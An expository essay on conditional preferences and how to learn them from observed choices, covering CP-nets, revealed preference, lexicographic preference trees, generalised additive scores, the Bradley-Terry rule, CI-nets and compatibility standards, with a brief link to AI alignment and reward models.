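# Learning conditional preferences from observed choices, and what they reveal about human values

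## Conditional preferences and the choices that show them

A conditional preference is a preference that depends on circumstances. For example, someone may prefer white wine with fish but red wine with meat. Philosophers have worked on the logic of preference since the mid-twentieth century. Economists study preferences to explain and predict what people choose, and computer scientists study them to build programs that can recommend a product without first asking the customer thousands of questions. Much of the work on conditional preferences is about writing them in a compact form and inferring them from a person's choices.

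The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. This section uses the word in the same sense, so "She prefers fish to meat" states a preference but "She likes fish" does not.

An *attribute* is a feature of an option, such as the main course or the wine, and it takes one of a few values. The customer ranks *alternatives*, which are complete options with a value for every attribute. If a dinner has only a main course and a wine, then fish with white wine is an alternative, but fish by itself is not. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 alternatives and more than half a million pairs to compare, which is too many to ask a customer about.

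### Other things equal

People get round the problem by talking about attributes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife, while they were choosing a living-room table, that a round table was better than a square one. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues quote his explanation in *CP-nets* (2011). He meant that a round table beats a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table beats any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "other things equal". It compares alternatives that agree in everything the speaker did not mention. Two alternatives that differ in exactly one attribute form a *swap*, the simplest comparison that a ceteris paribus statement covers.

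Without the qualification "other things equal", a person's desires can imply that she is indifferent between outcomes she doesn't value equally. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, formally defined preference with this qualification, called ceteris paribus preference, for artificial intelligence, where planning programs had until then used goals that a situation either met or failed to meet. Suppose that wanting fish meant that every dinner with fish is at least as good as every dinner without it, and that wanting cake meant the same for cake. Then a dinner with fish but no cake and a dinner with cake but no fish would each have to be at least as good as the other. The diner would have to be indifferent between them, whatever she actually thinks of fish and cake. Doyle and colleagues prove that, under this reading, all outcomes that satisfy some but not all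 of a person's desires tie. Adding "other things equal" removes the tie, because each desire then ranks only dinners that are otherwise the same, and these two differ in both fish and cake.

Their logic also covers preferences that hold only in some conditions. They describe a person who prefers not to stand in the rain, and who prefers to wear a raincoat when it rains and to go without one when it is dry. Other things equal, she desires to stay out of the rain, but she desires neither to wear a raincoat nor to go without one. If only rainy days are considered, wearing the raincoat does count as a desire. Sachdev (2007), in *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories*, shows how to write such conditional preferences in the same language. "If *t*, then *p* over *q*" becomes "(*t* and *p*) over (*t* and *q*)", provided that *t* concerns different attributes from *p* and *q*. For example,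 "if it rains, coat over no coat" becomes "(rain and coat) over (rain and no coat)".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives a harder case. A man prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. If "ceteris paribus" means "all else equal", this is no counterexample, because the two glasses differ in poison as well as in colour. Some logicians prefer to read it as "all else normal", which excludes the case because poisoned wine is not normal. The formalism in the rest of this section uses the "all else equal" reading. It works only if the list of attributes includes everything that matters to the person, and an ordinary list of wine attributes would not include poison.

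### The diner's CP-net

A person has many ceteris paribus preferences, and they interact. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, proposed to organise them in a graph, and *CP-nets* set out the theory at length. (The two papers date from 1999 and 2004, some years before their online copies.)

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from one attribute to another when the value of the first affects the preference on the second, and the first is then called a *parent attribute* of the second. Each attribute has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values from best to worst. Each row is a ceteris paribus statement in the following sense. Let *u* be the parents' values in that row, and let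 *y* stand for values of all the remaining attributes. A complete ranking of the alternatives agrees with the row if, whenever the row ranks *x* above *x′*, the ranking places *uxy* above *ux′y* for every possible *y*. It fits the net if it agrees with every row of every table.

The running example is a diner who prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. The main course has no parent and is the only parent of the wine.

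| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | fish | white over red |
| Wine | meat | red over white |

There are four possible dinners. The fish row of the wine table places fish-white above fish-red, and the meat row places meat-red above meat-white. That gives two pairs with nothing yet to connect them. The connection comes from the main course: fish beats meat when the wine stays the same, so fish-red ranks above meat-red. Writing ≻ for "ranks above" and joining the three comparisons end to end gives

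fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white.

The main-course row also places fish-white above meat-white, but the chain already contains that comparison. Only one ranking fits the net's three rows.

In a CP-net, a parent attribute automatically takes priority over the attributes that depend on it. Nobody asked the diner whether a wrong wine is worse than a wrong main course, yet fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one. Boutilier and colleagues, who work through the same structure with soup and wine, call this somewhat surprising.

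A real diner might not accept this. If she has a bottle of red open, she might rather have the meat, and then "fish over meat, other things equal" is false of her, since it was supposed to hold whichever wine is on the table. Her preference on the main course depends on the wine and her preference on the wine depends on the main course, so the graph contains a cycle. A CP-net may contain cycles, but the tables in a cycle can contradict one another, so that no ranking fits them. Her tables don't, because she wants the two to match, and fish with white and meat with red are both good dinners. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every net without a cycle has at least one ranking that fits it. They confine most of their theory to such nets, and add that they found it hard to think of natural examples with cycles, because a cycle makes all its attributes equally important.

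A similar difficulty arises if a diner prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, but is indifferent between fish and meat, other things equal. She then prefers fish-white to fish-red, which ties with meat-red, which she prefers to meat-white, which ties with fish-white. No ranking allows this, because fish-white would have to rank above itself. Anyone who holds the two wine rules must therefore care which main course comes with at least one of the wines.

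### What follows from a net, and what does not

Suppose dinner also includes a dessert, either cake or fruit, and the diner prefers cake whatever else she eats. Dessert has no parent and is not a parent of any other variable. There are now eight possible dinners, which form 28 pairs.

Twelve of the pairs are swaps, which can be ranked directly from the tables. Ranking other pairs requires combining rows. For example, fish-red-cake and meat-white-fruit differ in all three attributes. In meat-white-fruit, changing the wine to red is an improvement because the main course is meat. The next step changes the meat to fish, which is always an improvement, and the last changes the fruit to cake. Each step is an improvement according to the table for the attribute it changes, and the result is fish-red-cake, so fish-red-cake ranks higher. The order of the steps matters because red wine would not have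 been an improvement if the meat had already been changed to fish.

A CP-net *entails* a comparison if the comparison holds in every complete ranking that fits the net. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a chain of single improving changes always establishes an entailed comparison. For nets without cycles, they also prove that if no chain leads from one dinner up to another, the net does not entail that the second is better. This is because one can build a complete ranking that respects every chain and still places the first dinner above the second.

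In the diner's net, chains settle ten pairs beyond the twelve swaps. The remaining six have no chain in either direction. In each of these, one meal has the better combination of main course and wine, and the other has the better dessert. For example, fish-white-fruit has the wine she prefers with fish, while fish-red-cake has the dessert she prefers. The diner has said which wine and which dessert she prefers, but not how much of one she would give up to get the other. Fourteen complete rankings without ties fit the net, and they disagree only about these six pairs.

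How much a net leaves open depends on its graph. If the wine rule were unconditional too, so that no attribute had a parent, the diner would have *separable preferences*, and nine of the 28 pairs would be open. Boutilier and colleagues also consider a net in which the first attribute is a parent of the second and the second is a parent of the third, which leaves only one pair open. In that pair, one outcome violates the preference for the first attribute, and the other violates the preferences for the second and third. The priority of parents over children doesn't determine whether two smaller violations outweigh one larger one. Adding conditions can therefore make a ranking more definite, because each arrow gives the parent priority over the child.

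We can find the best dinner even when some pairs are open. We first give each attribute with no parents its top value, then follow the arrows, choosing the best value for each attribute given its parents' values. The diner gets fish, then white wine, then cake. This takes one step per attribute, whereas searching through all the alternatives would take 1,024 steps for ten two-valued attributes.

The same sweep works when circumstances have fixed some attributes. If the kitchen has run out of fish, the main course is meat, and the sweep fills in red wine and cake. If the only open bottle is red, the sweep still starts with the main course and picks fish, since the diner prefers fish with either wine. An *optimal choice* is the alternative a person picks in this way from everything available once circumstances have fixed some attributes. The sweep always finds it. If we start from any dinner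 the circumstances allow and set each free attribute to its best value in the same order, each step either improves the dinner or leaves it unchanged, and we end at the same dinner wherever we started.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical record viewer that displays six items, including a CT scan, an X-ray and the doctor's notes, according to a physician's CP-net. By default, the viewer hides the scan and shows the X-ray divided into segments. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the viewer keeps that choice fixed and recomputes the rest of the display, which then shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

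### From choices back to preferences

So far the diner has stated her preferences, but a waiter can also learn something about them from what she orders. If she orders the fish with white wine when the meat with red was also available, he may conclude that she prefers the first meal to the second. Economists call this *revealed preference*.

Paul Samuelson began the revealed preference programme in 1938, hoping to rid economics of mental quantities that nobody could observe. The programme ended up producing tools for building preference rankings from choice data. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes it from two philosophical theses that now share its name. The first is that economists should admit only choices as evidence, and the second is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Beck argues against the second. The waiter can treat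 the diner's orders as evidence of what she prefers without accepting either thesis, and he can also believe her if she tells him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest form of the inference, which counts *x* as at least as good as *y* if the person chose *x* from some set of options that also contained *y*. It counts *x* as strictly better only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. A single order therefore doesn't show that the diner strictly prefers the dinner she chose, since she could have been indifferent and picked at random. It also doesn't show how the rejected dinners compare with one another, so if she orders fish with white wine, the waiter cannot tell which wine she would drink with meat.

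The inference works only if the diner's choices are consistent. The usual requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses *x* when *y* is available, then she never chooses *y* and rejects *x* from another set that contains both. Sensible people can violate it. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a dinner guest called Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. In another, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine. Both choices make sense because the set of options changed what the options meant. Without the orange, taking the apple meant taking the last piece of fruit, and the visitor learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine.

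Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later food choices badly. Her choice reveals a preference between the options as she saw them, but the observer needs more information than the choice itself to know how she saw them.

The description of a choice has to include its circumstances. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose example Beck also discusses, describes a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If an observer records only the drinks, the woman's choices violate the weak axiom, because she chooses coffee over tea and then tea over coffee. If the observer also records the meeting, the same choices show a conditional preference,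 with the meeting as the parent attribute. Erna's choices can be explained in the same way if "last piece in the bowl" becomes an attribute. But an observer who may add a new circumstance whenever two choices clash can explain any behaviour, and will have learned nothing about the next case. A useful description has a small number of the right attributes, and the data alone are not enough to identify them.

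Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want, face the waiter's problem on a larger scale. Behaviour is one of their main sources of evidence about human values, and a system that learns from it will have to act in situations where it has never observed anyone choose. Suppose a program observes the diner only on evenings when she eats fish. The rules "white over red" and "white over red with fish" fit its records equally well. If it adopts the shorter rule, it will make no mistakes until she orders steak, and then it will confidently pour the wrong wine. The program must learn the condition to learn her preference, and even then it may misjudge why she wants the wine, because a preference is not the same as a value. Structures other than CP-nets can also express such conditions, and they differ in what a learner can infer from the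 same few evenings.

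## Deciding which kind of preference structure to look for

Before a program can learn the diner's preferences, somebody has to decide what kind of structure it will look for. Suppose it looks only for separable preferences, so it assumes she ranks the wines the same way whatever she eats. But she orders white with fish and red with meat. No separable structure fits both, so the program must either report failure or treat some of her orders as mistakes. If she eats fish four evenings out of five, it will probably infer that she prefers white and treat every order of red as a mistake.

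A richer form avoids this mistake but takes more data to learn. Computer scientists measure richness with the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. Suppose a person says which alternative she prefers in each of several pairs. If the form includes a structure to match every possible combination of answers, her answers on some pairs don't help predict the rest. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the form can match every combination. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to it.

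Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, prove that the VC dimension is at most 2ⁿ − 1 for n two-valued attributes, which is 1,023 for ten attributes. There are 2ⁿ alternatives, so if we draw 2ⁿ pairs as lines between them, some of the lines must form a loop. One possible combination of answers would prefer each alternative in the loop to the next, all the way round, and no ranking allows that. Some forms reach this limit.

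| Form | VC dimension, ten two-valued attributes |
|---|---|
| Separable CP-net | 10 |
| CP-net, at most one parent per attribute | at least 19 |
| CP-net, at most two parents per attribute | at least 35 |
| CP-net without cycles, any number of parents | 1,023 |
| Lexicographic, nothing conditional | 10 |
| Lexicographic, conditional preferences | 1,023 |
| Sum of scores for single attributes | 10 |
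| Sum of scores for single attributes and pairs | at most 55 |

The CP-net figures follow from formulas that Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) derived for swaps in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*. The lexicographic figures come from Booth and colleagues, and the figures for scores come from counting the numbers a learner has to fill in.

### CP-nets with few parents

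A separable CP-net for ten two-valued attributes has ten one-row tables, and ten swaps are enough to fill them in. If each attribute may have up to two parents, a table can have four rows. Without a limit, one attribute could depend on the other nine and need a table of 512 rows.

Limiting the number of parents means assuming that people consider only a few circumstances at a time. This seems reasonable for wine, but the limit can still be too low. If the diner's choice of wine depends on both the main course and the sauce, a learner limited to one parent has the same problem as the separable learner had with fish and meat.

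CP-nets are easiest to learn from swaps, which are choices between two options that differ in only one attribute. If two dinners differ only in the wine, the diner's choice must come from the wine table, and the rest of the dinner determines which row applies. But diners seldom face such a choice, and when dinners differ in several attributes, many chains of improvements could explain the one chosen. Alanazi and colleagues report an earlier result that even checking whether a net agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The result holds for nets with at most two parents per attribute and pairs that differ in at most two attributes.

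Even a perfectly learned CP-net leaves many trade-offs unresolved. The diner's net, for example, did not rank a dinner with the better wine against one with the better dessert. The other forms each have a way to resolve such trade-offs.

### Attributes in order of importance

A person with lexicographic preferences compares two alternatives on the attribute that matters most to her, and looks at the next attribute only if they tie. Booth and colleagues describe a computer buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops she looks next at colour and prefers yellow, because she does not want to be seen at a meeting with the usual black one. Among desktops she looks at the optical drive before colour, and she prefers black. The type of computer therefore affects both which colour she prefers and how much colour matters. A CP-net could express the first effect but not the second.

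A *lexicographic preference tree* can express both. The most important attribute is at the top, and the tree may branch on its value, with a different attribute next on each branch. Each node also has a table that ranks the values of its attribute. To compare two computers, we start at the top and follow the branches they share until we reach an attribute on which they differ.

A tree of this kind ranks every pair, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Fourteen complete rankings fit the diner's net for main course, wine and dessert, and only five of them are lexicographic. If dessert comes first, every dinner with cake beats every dinner with fruit, which gives one ranking. If the main course comes first, either wine or dessert can come second, and the order can differ between fish and meat, which gives four more. The other nine involve compromise. For example, she might prefer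 meat-red-cake to fish-red-fruit, but fish-white-fruit to meat-red-cake. She would give up fish with the wrong wine to get cake, but not fish with the right wine. No tree that fits her net can express this, because the first preference requires dessert to outrank the main course, and meat-red-cake would then also have to rank above fish-white-fruit.

Booth and colleagues' learning method builds a tree from the top down. At each node, it looks for an attribute whose values it can rank without contradicting any of the comparisons that the nodes above have not settled. In one example, a buyer prefers a yellow laptop to an otherwise identical black one, and a black desktop to an otherwise identical yellow one. Colour can't go at the top, because neither ranking of the colours fits both choices. Once the type of computer is at the top, colour can have a separate ranking for each type.

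However, none of the comparisons in that example is between a laptop and a desktop. The method has to rank one above the other arbitrarily, so the tree places every laptop above every desktop, or the reverse. A CP-net learner could leave at least some of those pairs unranked.

For five of the six kinds of tree that Booth and colleagues study, the method finds a fitting tree whenever one exists. It can fail on the sixth kind, where importance is conditional but preferences are not, and the learner does not know the preferences in advance. Ranking the colours on one branch then fixes their ranking on every other branch, so an early choice can make it impossible to complete the tree. Conditional preferences raise the VC dimension to its maximum, but Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees, which programs use to sort things into categories, have a VC dimension of the same order and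 still work well in practice.

Lexicographic trees can also be learned from data that don't include the rejected options, as is usually the case with a shop's sales records. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people are more likely to buy things they rank higher, and looks for the tree that gives the items sold the best average rank. It proves that the number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. This is consistent with the high VC dimension because the task here is to place popular items near the top, and mistakes among rarely bought items count for little. The method learns a single ranking from many people's purchases, so it works only to the extent that the customers agree.

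Another advantage of trees is that people can read them. Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, built a prototype in which a user chooses between pairs of cars, sees the tree learned from those choices and can correct it. In their example, the user says that the purchase price should matter more than the number of seats, and that she prefers a medium price to a low one. The program keeps her corrections fixed and relearns the rest of the tree. Allen and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype in a user study, so it is unclear how well people can judge a tree of their own preferences.

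### Rules between any two descriptions

The logical theories that Sachdev studies consist of rules that each rank one description above another, other things equal. A description may mention several attributes, and the theories have neither a graph nor an order of importance. For example, a rule might rank fish with fruit above meat with cake. This rule settles a trade-off that the diner's CP-net left open, and a learner can add it without assuming anything about her other trade-offs.

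The difficulty is the number of possible rules. A description can require a feature, forbid it or not mention it, so ten features allow 3¹⁰ descriptions and about 3.5 billion ordered pairs of them, each a possible rule. A theory can be any consistent set of these rules. Sachdev calculates that a standard accuracy guarantee then requires a number of examples exponential in the number of features. This calculation is pessimistic because many sets of rules produce the same ranking, but any form that can express every ranking still has the maximum VC dimension.

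If the person has only one rule, learning it is easy. The learner starts with a full description of the first alternative the person prefers and crosses out every feature on which a later preferred alternative differs. It does the same with the alternatives she rejects, and the features left in the two descriptions form the rule. This doesn't work with several rules, because the learner does not know which rule produced which choice.

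Sachdev's solution is to let the learner ask questions and look only for rules that mention at most *k* features. For a fixed *k*, the number of questions is polynomial in the number of features. Short rules also cover more comparisons. With ten features, a rule that mentions two of them covers 256 comparisons, while a rule that mentions six covers 16. If rules of every length are equally common, a learner that stops at three features misses about an eighth of the comparisons, and it misses more if longer rules are more common. Sachdev also gives roughly an eighth for the case where the number of rules grows in proportion to their length, but the formula in the thesis comes to about five sixteenths.

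The rules that such a learner misses are often exceptions. "Red over white, unless the red is poisoned and the white is not" is a longer rule than "red over white", and the exception applies to few comparisons. The number of comparisons a rule affects is therefore a poor measure of how much harm missing it could do.

### Scores

A score gives each alternative a number, and the person prefers the alternative with the higher number. If the score is a sum with one term for each attribute, it can't express conditional preferences. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone who prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. Such a sum can't represent both preferences, because the term for beef would have to be both larger and smaller than the term for fish.

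Their solution is to score small groups of attributes together and add up the results, which is called *generalised additive independence*. In the example, one table lists scores for each pairing of main course and wine, and another for each pairing of main course and condiment. With red wine and mustard, beef gets 5 + 7 = 12 and fish gets 1 + 2 = 3. With white wine and lemon, fish gets 4 + 5 = 9 and beef gets 2 + 3 = 5.

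Modeling the preferences of the diner with the cake requires one table of scores for the main course and wine together. Suppose fish-white scores 3, fish-red 2, meat-red 1 and meat-white 0, and cake adds 1.5. Then meat-red-cake scores 2.5, between fish-red-fruit at 2 and fish-white-fruit at 3, which is the compromise that no lexicographic tree could express.

Scores can be learned without swaps, because every observed preference means that one alternative's scores add up to more than the other's, whichever attributes the two differ in. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds scores that satisfy all these inequalities at once. Bigot and colleagues prove that this is efficient as long as the groups of attributes have a fixed maximum size. They suggest starting with single attributes and allowing larger groups only if the smaller ones fail to explain the choices.

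Many different sets of scores can fit the same choices but disagree about other comparisons. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, consider someone who ranks four items one at a time, with the fourth best and the first worst. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Added up, the first set puts the best and worst items together above the middle two, while the second puts them below. Their method makes a prediction only when all the simplest models that fit the data agree on it. It uses the scores to work out a ranking, without assuming that their sizes mean anything.

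The *Bradley-Terry rule* does give the sizes a meaning. It turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Here s(x) is the score of x. If two dinners have equal scores, the diner picks each half the time. If one scores a point more, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if three points more, about 95%. The rule allows for some inconsistent choices, so they are no longer a problem. Her choices can still show that the rule is wrong. If she picks fish-white over fish-red 73% of the time, and fish-red over meat-red 73% of the time, the rule predicts that she will pick fish-white over meat-red about 88% of the time.

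This tolerance causes problems when preferences are conditional. Suppose that the diner eats fish half the time and the learner records only the wine. The data show white half the time and red half the time, so the learner gives them equal scores and infers that she has no preference. A learner that assumed consistent choices would at least have produced a contradiction. The rule also treats steady choices as strong preferences, so someone who only slightly prefers cake to fruit but always orders cake will appear to have a very strong preference for it.

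Developers of language models also learn scores from comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry rule. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces how they came to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge an output, and to use it to train the language model. The reward model is a neural network that can in principle capture any condition that appears in its input, but nobody can read those conditions from it as they could from a CP-net or a tree.

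The results also depend on what developers assume people are comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contrasts two assumptions about how people judge short stretches of behaviour. People might add up the reward collected along the way, or they might consider regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Regret described people's actual preferences better, and the choice of assumption affected how well the learned reward functions performed.

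### When more is never worse

The forms described so far do not assume that the person wants any particular thing. A common assumption in economics is *monotonicity*, which means that having more of the listed goods is never worse. In its strict version, having more is always better. According to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), economists usually assume the strict version when people choose between bundles of goods, and this restriction is very useful for recovering preferences from choices.

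*Conditional Importance Networks* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, 2009) proposes a form built on strict monotonicity, meaning that a person always prefers having a good to not having it. The paper addresses fair division, in which several people share out goods and may be unable or unwilling to put numbers on what they want. Each good is an attribute with two values, present or absent. Since "present" always ranks above "absent", a table stating this for each good would be redundant. A *conditional importance network*, or CI-net, instead records which goods matter more than which others.

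A CI-net is a set of statements of the form "if I have these goods and lack those, this set of goods matters more to me than that set, other things equal". For example, someone packing a lunch might say, "If I have bread, cheese matters more to me than grapes." She then prefers a lunch with bread and cheese to one with bread and grapes, as long as the rest of the lunch is the same. She might add, "If I have no bread, grapes matter more than cheese." The sets can also differ in size, as in "bread matters more than cheese and grapes together".

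Bread, cheese and grapes make eight possible lunches, from nothing to all three, and therefore 28 pairs.

| Pairs of lunches | Number | What ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| One lunch contains the other | 19 | monotonicity |
| One good against another, without the third | 3 | trade-offs |
| One good against another, each with the third | 3 | trade-offs |
| One good against the other two together | 3 | trade-offs |

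Monotonicity ranks 19 pairs before anyone has made a choice, and only 48 of the 40,320 complete rankings of eight lunches are compatible with it. The learner must infer the other nine pairs from trade-offs, and one choice can settle several of them. Suppose she takes bread over cheese and grapes together, and this reflects a strict preference. By monotonicity, she prefers cheese and grapes together to cheese alone, so she must also prefer bread to cheese. Similar inferences bring the number of settled pairs to seven of the nine. The other two pairs compare cheese with grapes, once with bread and once without it, and her two conditional statements settle those.

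Learning a CI-net therefore requires quite different data from learning a CP-net. When the attributes are goods, a swap compares a bundle with the same bundle plus one more good. Monotonicity already implies that she prefers the larger bundle, so a CI-net learner gains nothing from the 12 swaps among the eight lunches. A CP-net learner would gain most from those 12, but here it would find only that she prefers having each good to not having it. The resulting CP-net would be separable and would not rank the nine pairs that a CI-net is meant to rank.

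Bouveret and colleagues prove that CI-nets can express every strict monotonic ranking, but not if their statements have no conditions or compare only single goods. Reasoning with CI-nets can be very slow, however. A CI-net ranks one bundle above another if a chain of steps leads down from the first to the second, where each step either removes goods or applies a statement. These chains can be exponentially long, and deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. The problem is easy if every statement compares two single goods unconditionally.

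Nobody appears to have published a method for learning CI-nets from choices. Bouveret and colleagues do not give one. *Learning Importance of Preferences* (Zhu and Truszczynski, 2016) lists utility functions, lexicographic orders and trees, and CP-nets as the forms that researchers had learned to build from data. The list does not include CI-nets. *Encoding monotonic multi-set preferences using CI-nets* (Diller and Hunter, 2016) extends CI-nets to bundles that can contain several copies of a good, but it covers how to represent such preferences, not how to learn them.

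Recording a choice as a CI-statement is simple. The goods in both bundles become the goods she holds, the goods in neither become the goods she lacks, and the goods in only one bundle form the two sets to compare. But with ten goods, the statement mentions all ten and covers only the pair she chose from. To cover other choices, a learner would have to decide which conditions to drop. Sachdev's question-asking method could in principle find CI-statements that mention few enough goods, without assuming monotonicity.

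A single choice can show that the monotonicity assumption is false. Suppose a waiter offers to add grapes to the diner's cheese salad for free, and she says no. If she prefers the salad without grapes, she ranks cheese above cheese with grapes. Monotonicity requires the opposite, so no CI-net fits her preferences. If she is indifferent, her preferences are consistent with the weaker version of monotonicity, but not with the strict version that CI-nets use. One could defend the assumption by arguing that the grapes were not really free, perhaps because she expected to be charged for them. In that case, the list of attributes is missing something that matters to her.

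If the learner treats her refusal as a mistake and keeps the assumption, it will go on recommending grapes, since the lunch with everything in it always ranks highest. It will also misread her other choices. Suppose that grapes make her ill and that she likes cheese better than bread. Offered either bread or a salad of cheese and grapes, she takes the bread. The learner infers from this choice that bread beats the salad, and from its assumption that the salad beats plain cheese. By the same reasoning that settled seven trade-offs from one choice, it wrongly concludes that she prefers bread to cheese.

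Scores don't require monotonicity. Gilbert and colleagues describe four items worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a penalty of 10 for having the first three together. Those three then score −4, which is worse than having nothing, although any one or two of them are better than nothing. Offering the items one at a time to someone with nothing would never reveal the problem. For ten goods, a full test of monotonicity would require all 5,120 swaps. A CI-net learner should therefore keep any swaps it observes, since they are the most direct evidence that it is using the wrong form.

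## Working out what one observed choice rules out

Each observed choice rules out some structures of the chosen form. How many it rules out depends on what the learner knows about the rejected options. A waiter who offers a diner two dinners and sees her take one knows exactly what she rejected. If she orders from the full menu, she rejects every other dinner the kitchen could make that evening. A receipt shows only what she bought, so someone who reads it a year later may not know whether she could have ordered fish.

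### Choices between two options

Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, describe a traveller who makes three choices between plane tickets. The tickets differ in airline (Aeroflot or KLM), time (day or night) and airport (Heathrow or Gatwick). A learner that looks for separable preferences must determine which airline, which time and which airport she prefers, so there are eight possible structures.

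In one choice, she takes a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick. She can't prefer all three of Aeroflot, day flights and Gatwick, because then the ticket she rejected would have been better in every way. So she must prefer at least one of KLM, night flights and Heathrow. The choice doesn't show that she prefers KLM in particular, since she may have put up with it to get to Heathrow. Logicians call a list of possibilities joined by "or" a *clause*, and every choice between two tickets gives one.

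| She takes | She rejects | Clause: she prefers | Structures ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLM, night, Heathrow | Aeroflot, day, Gatwick | KLM or night or Heathrow | 1 |
| Aeroflot, night, Heathrow | KLM, day, Heathrow | Aeroflot or night | 2 |
| KLM, day, Heathrow | KLM, night, Heathrow | day | 4 |

The bottom row shows that she prefers day flights. The clause in the middle row then requires Aeroflot, and the clause in the top row requires Heathrow. Together, the three choices rule out seven of the eight structures. The swap in the bottom row rules out four, and each further difference between the tickets halves the number that a choice rules out.

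The remaining structure predicts that she would like an Aeroflot day flight to Heathrow best, although nobody has offered her one. Lang and Mengin note that it does not predict whether she would prefer an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick or an Aeroflot night flight to Heathrow. But her choices settle this, because she took a KLM night flight to Heathrow over the Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick, and she would like the night flight even more with Aeroflot. A learner should therefore keep the choices even after it has found a structure that fits them.

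If she later chooses an Aeroflot night flight to Gatwick over an Aeroflot day flight there, the new clause is "night". This contradicts "day", so no separable structure fits her choices. Lang and Mengin suggest that she may prefer day flights with KLM and night flights with Aeroflot.

### Three standards of fit

The clauses require only that the structure not contradict any choice taken individually, which Lang and Mengin call *weak compatibility*. *Strong compatibility* requires one complete ranking that fits the structure and contains all the choices. The strictest standard requires the structure to *imply* every choice.

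Lang and Mengin argue that the strictest standard, entailment, is too strict. Suppose someone wants to be rich and wants good weather tomorrow, and would choose wealth if she could have only one. A CP-net can entail this trade-off only through a chain of improvements, each changing one thing, that leads from good weather alone to wealth alone. The chain has to pass through having both or having neither, so one of its steps takes away the good weather. That step is never an improvement, because she prefers good weather whether or not she is rich. No CP-net entails all her preferences, so a learner that requires entailment will report failure, even though "rich over poor, good weather over bad" describes her correctly.

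From the traveller's three original choices, such a learner could infer conditional preferences that the choices give no evidence for, which is worse than failing. No separable structure entails those choices, but the following CP-net does. She prefers Heathrow to Gatwick, Aeroflot when flying to Heathrow but KLM when flying to Gatwick, and night flights with Aeroflot but day flights with KLM. Starting from the Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick, this net counts switching to night, then to KLM, then to Heathrow as successive improvements, ending at the ticket she chose. The learner would add these conditions only because they turn a trade-off into a chain of improvements.

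Weak compatibility can be too lenient. Suppose the traveller, after her three original choices, takes an Aeroflot night flight to Gatwick over a KLM day flight to Heathrow. The separable structure satisfies the new clause, since she prefers Aeroflot. But here the airline outweighed the time and the airport together, whereas the airport earlier outweighed the airline and the time together. Her choices and her preference for day flights now form a loop:

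Aeroflot-night-Gatwick ≻ KLM-day-Heathrow ≻ KLM-night-Heathrow ≻ Aeroflot-day-Gatwick ≻ Aeroflot-night-Gatwick.

No ranking can contain a loop, so the structure is not strongly compatible with her choices. Since no other separable structure satisfies the clauses, her preferences cannot be separable. The learner can conclude this even though no two of her choices contradict each other. Lang and Mengin give an abstract case with the same kind of loop.

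The lenient standard makes more sense for a group. In another of Lang and Mengin's examples, everyone would like both an invitation to a fine dinner and a $50 award, but people disagree about which they prefer. No single ranking fits all their choices, but a structure in which both things are good is correct for everyone.

### How hard it is to find a structure that fits

For separable preferences, a program can check in polynomial time whether any structure implies the observed choices. Each choice then requires the person to prefer the chosen option's value on every attribute where the two options differ. The program collects these requirements and looks for a conflict.

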